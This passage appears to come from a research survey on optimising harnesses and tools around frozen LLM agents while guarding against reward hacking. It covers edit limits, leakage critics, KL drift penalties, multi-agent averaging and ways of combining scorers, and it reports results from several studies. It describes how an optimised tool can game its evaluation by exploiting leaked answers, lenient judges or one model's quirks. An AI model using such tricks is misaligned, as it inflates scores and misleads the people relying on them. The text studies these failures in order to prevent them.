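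Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested on other benchmarks. They evolved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks, with several limits on the search. The number of edits per version shrinks over time. A critic rejects benchmark-specific edits before they are scored, so a version with a leaked answer never gets the high score that would attract imitation. A new harness $H'$ must also satisfy

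$$\hat S(H') \ge S^* - \delta,$$

where $\hat S$ is the measured score, $S^*$ the best score so far and $\delta$ the normal variation between runs of the unchanged starting harness. This stops the search from sliding downhill in steps too small to notice. If the score rises by more than $\delta$, the permitted increase in token use depends on the size of the rise. Components that stop earning their keep become candidates for deletion.

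| Harness | Legal tasks, training | Legal tasks, held out | Three other work benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Search without the limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Search with the limits | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted search gained three times as much in training as the restricted one, but almost nothing on the other benchmarks. The two evolved harnesses scored nearly the same on the 40 held-out legal tasks, so testing on those tasks would not have exposed the problem. Most of the difference is a shift gap, which appears when the harnesses are run on other benchmarks.

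Judging models score the legal tasks and at least two of the three other benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from a style that judging models score highly. Xia, Han and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on engineering designs, which simulators grade, and gained 4.9 points in training and 4.3 on another benchmark. Extra computation is harder to rule out as a cause, because the restricted harness uses 55% more tokens than the original, and they accept that this accounts for part of the gain.

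### Penalizing drift

When training adjusts a tool's weights, the usual counterpart of an edit limit is a penalty for moving away from the starting tool $T_0$:

$$J_\beta(T) = J_D(T) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_{T_0}).$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the tool's distribution over outputs, and a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to its starting distribution. Training should then make an initially unlikely output common only if its extra reward outweighs the penalty for the change.

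FORGE tests this directly on a trained tool, starting with the router from the second stage. The figures are average $F_1$ on two of the test sets.

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Average $F_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 |
| 0.01 | 42.6 |
| 0.05, adjusted during training | 43.4 |
| 0.20 | 41.9 |

Without the penalty, the router did slightly worse than always giving the model full passages (40.7), and its answers used about two-thirds more tokens than the default router's. A moderate penalty clearly helped. I am less sure that it prevented inflation, because the reward includes both $F_1$ and token cost, and the router without the penalty did worse on both. It may have overfitted the training questions, or its training may have been unstable. Telling these apart would require the router's training rewards.

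The evidence from models trained directly is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. When the trained model is a tool, the penalty also applies only to the tool's output, and one added line of advice there can completely change the agent's answers. Cetin and colleagues avoid part of this problem with the second term in their teacher's reward, which compares the teacher with its student instead of with an earlier version of itself.

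### Training against several agents

A tool can also train with several frozen agents at once. With $m$ agents $A_1, \dots, A_m$, the objective becomes

$$J(T) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[R(x, A_j(x, T(x)))\big].$$

When the tool's reward is averaged over three agents, a trick that works on only one of them adds a third as much reward as it would if the tool were trained with that agent alone. Averaging therefore helps prevent the tool from fitting one model's quirks. It does little to prevent the tool from exploiting leaked answers or a lenient scorer, because a trick that works on all three agents still gets its full reward.

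*EASE* (2026) trained a single curator, a tool that manages written skills, with three frozen agents. This shared curator beat curators trained for each agent separately by 1.9 to 2.7 points. With three agents not used in its training, it beat the strongest alternative by 2.1 to 3.8 points. When the separately trained curators were swapped between agents, they scored 2.3 to 10.0 points below the curator trained for that agent. But the shared curator also adapts its choices to the agent it is serving, and the separate curators came from a different method, so the gain may owe as much to these differences as to the number of agents.

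Training a tool with one agent is sometimes enough for it to help others. *FlowSteer* (2026) trained a workflow planner with only GPT-OSS-120B carrying out its plans, and the planner improved all six agents tested, by an average of 11 points on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In *VERSE* (2026), by contrast, ten harnesses evolved for one agent brought almost no average gain to two others. The parts that did carry over fixed common errors, such as badly quoted shell commands. Whether a tool helps other agents seems to depend more on what it learned than on how many agents it was trained with.

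A related change is to average the reward over several attempts by the same agent. Suppose an agent solves a problem 5% of the time and a hint does nothing. If the hint earns a reward of 1 whenever any of 16 attempts succeeds, its expected reward is 0.56, compared with 0.05 if it earns the share of attempts that succeed. Labiad and colleagues defined rewards of both types for their hint writer, and say the averaged one favours ideas that help reliably. Subtracting a baseline, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues do in s3, doesn't have this effect.

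### Combining several scorers

How a developer combines scorers matters as much as how many there are. If the reward is the average score, a tool can raise it by exploiting the most lenient scorer and ignoring the rest. QAgent's half point for mentioning the answer anywhere has this weakness. If the reward is the lowest score, the tool has to satisfy every scorer, but a scorer that wrongly rejects good answers can block useful behaviour. The search limits in *RRSI* work like the lowest-score rule, since a high score can't make up for a failed leakage check or an excessive cost.

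I know of little direct evidence on tools trained with several measures of answer quality. In FORGE, the closest example, the router scored 59.1 when the reward came from the answer key in the first two stages and from a judge in the third. It scored 58.6 with the judge alone and 59.5 with the key alone. Those differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

Combining rewards has had mixed results for models trained directly. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generated 50 reward functions and added the best of them to three basic checks of correctness. The combinations reached an $F_1$ of 0.78 to 0.80, better than any single generated reward. Five rewards picked at random from the same pool reached only 0.047, so adding scorers without checking them can be far worse than using one. Extra scorers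 also don't help when they share a mistake, as happened with the five judges that Yue and Vance combined.

A scorer can also become a worse guide as the tool changes. *TRPrompt* (2025) trains a prompt writer on written feedback instead of a number. When the team kept the target feedback fixed, performance fell with each round on every dataset, which they interpret as overfitting to poor feedback. Updating the scorer during training may help, but scores from different rounds are then no longer comparable, so the developer also needs a separate, fixed measure.
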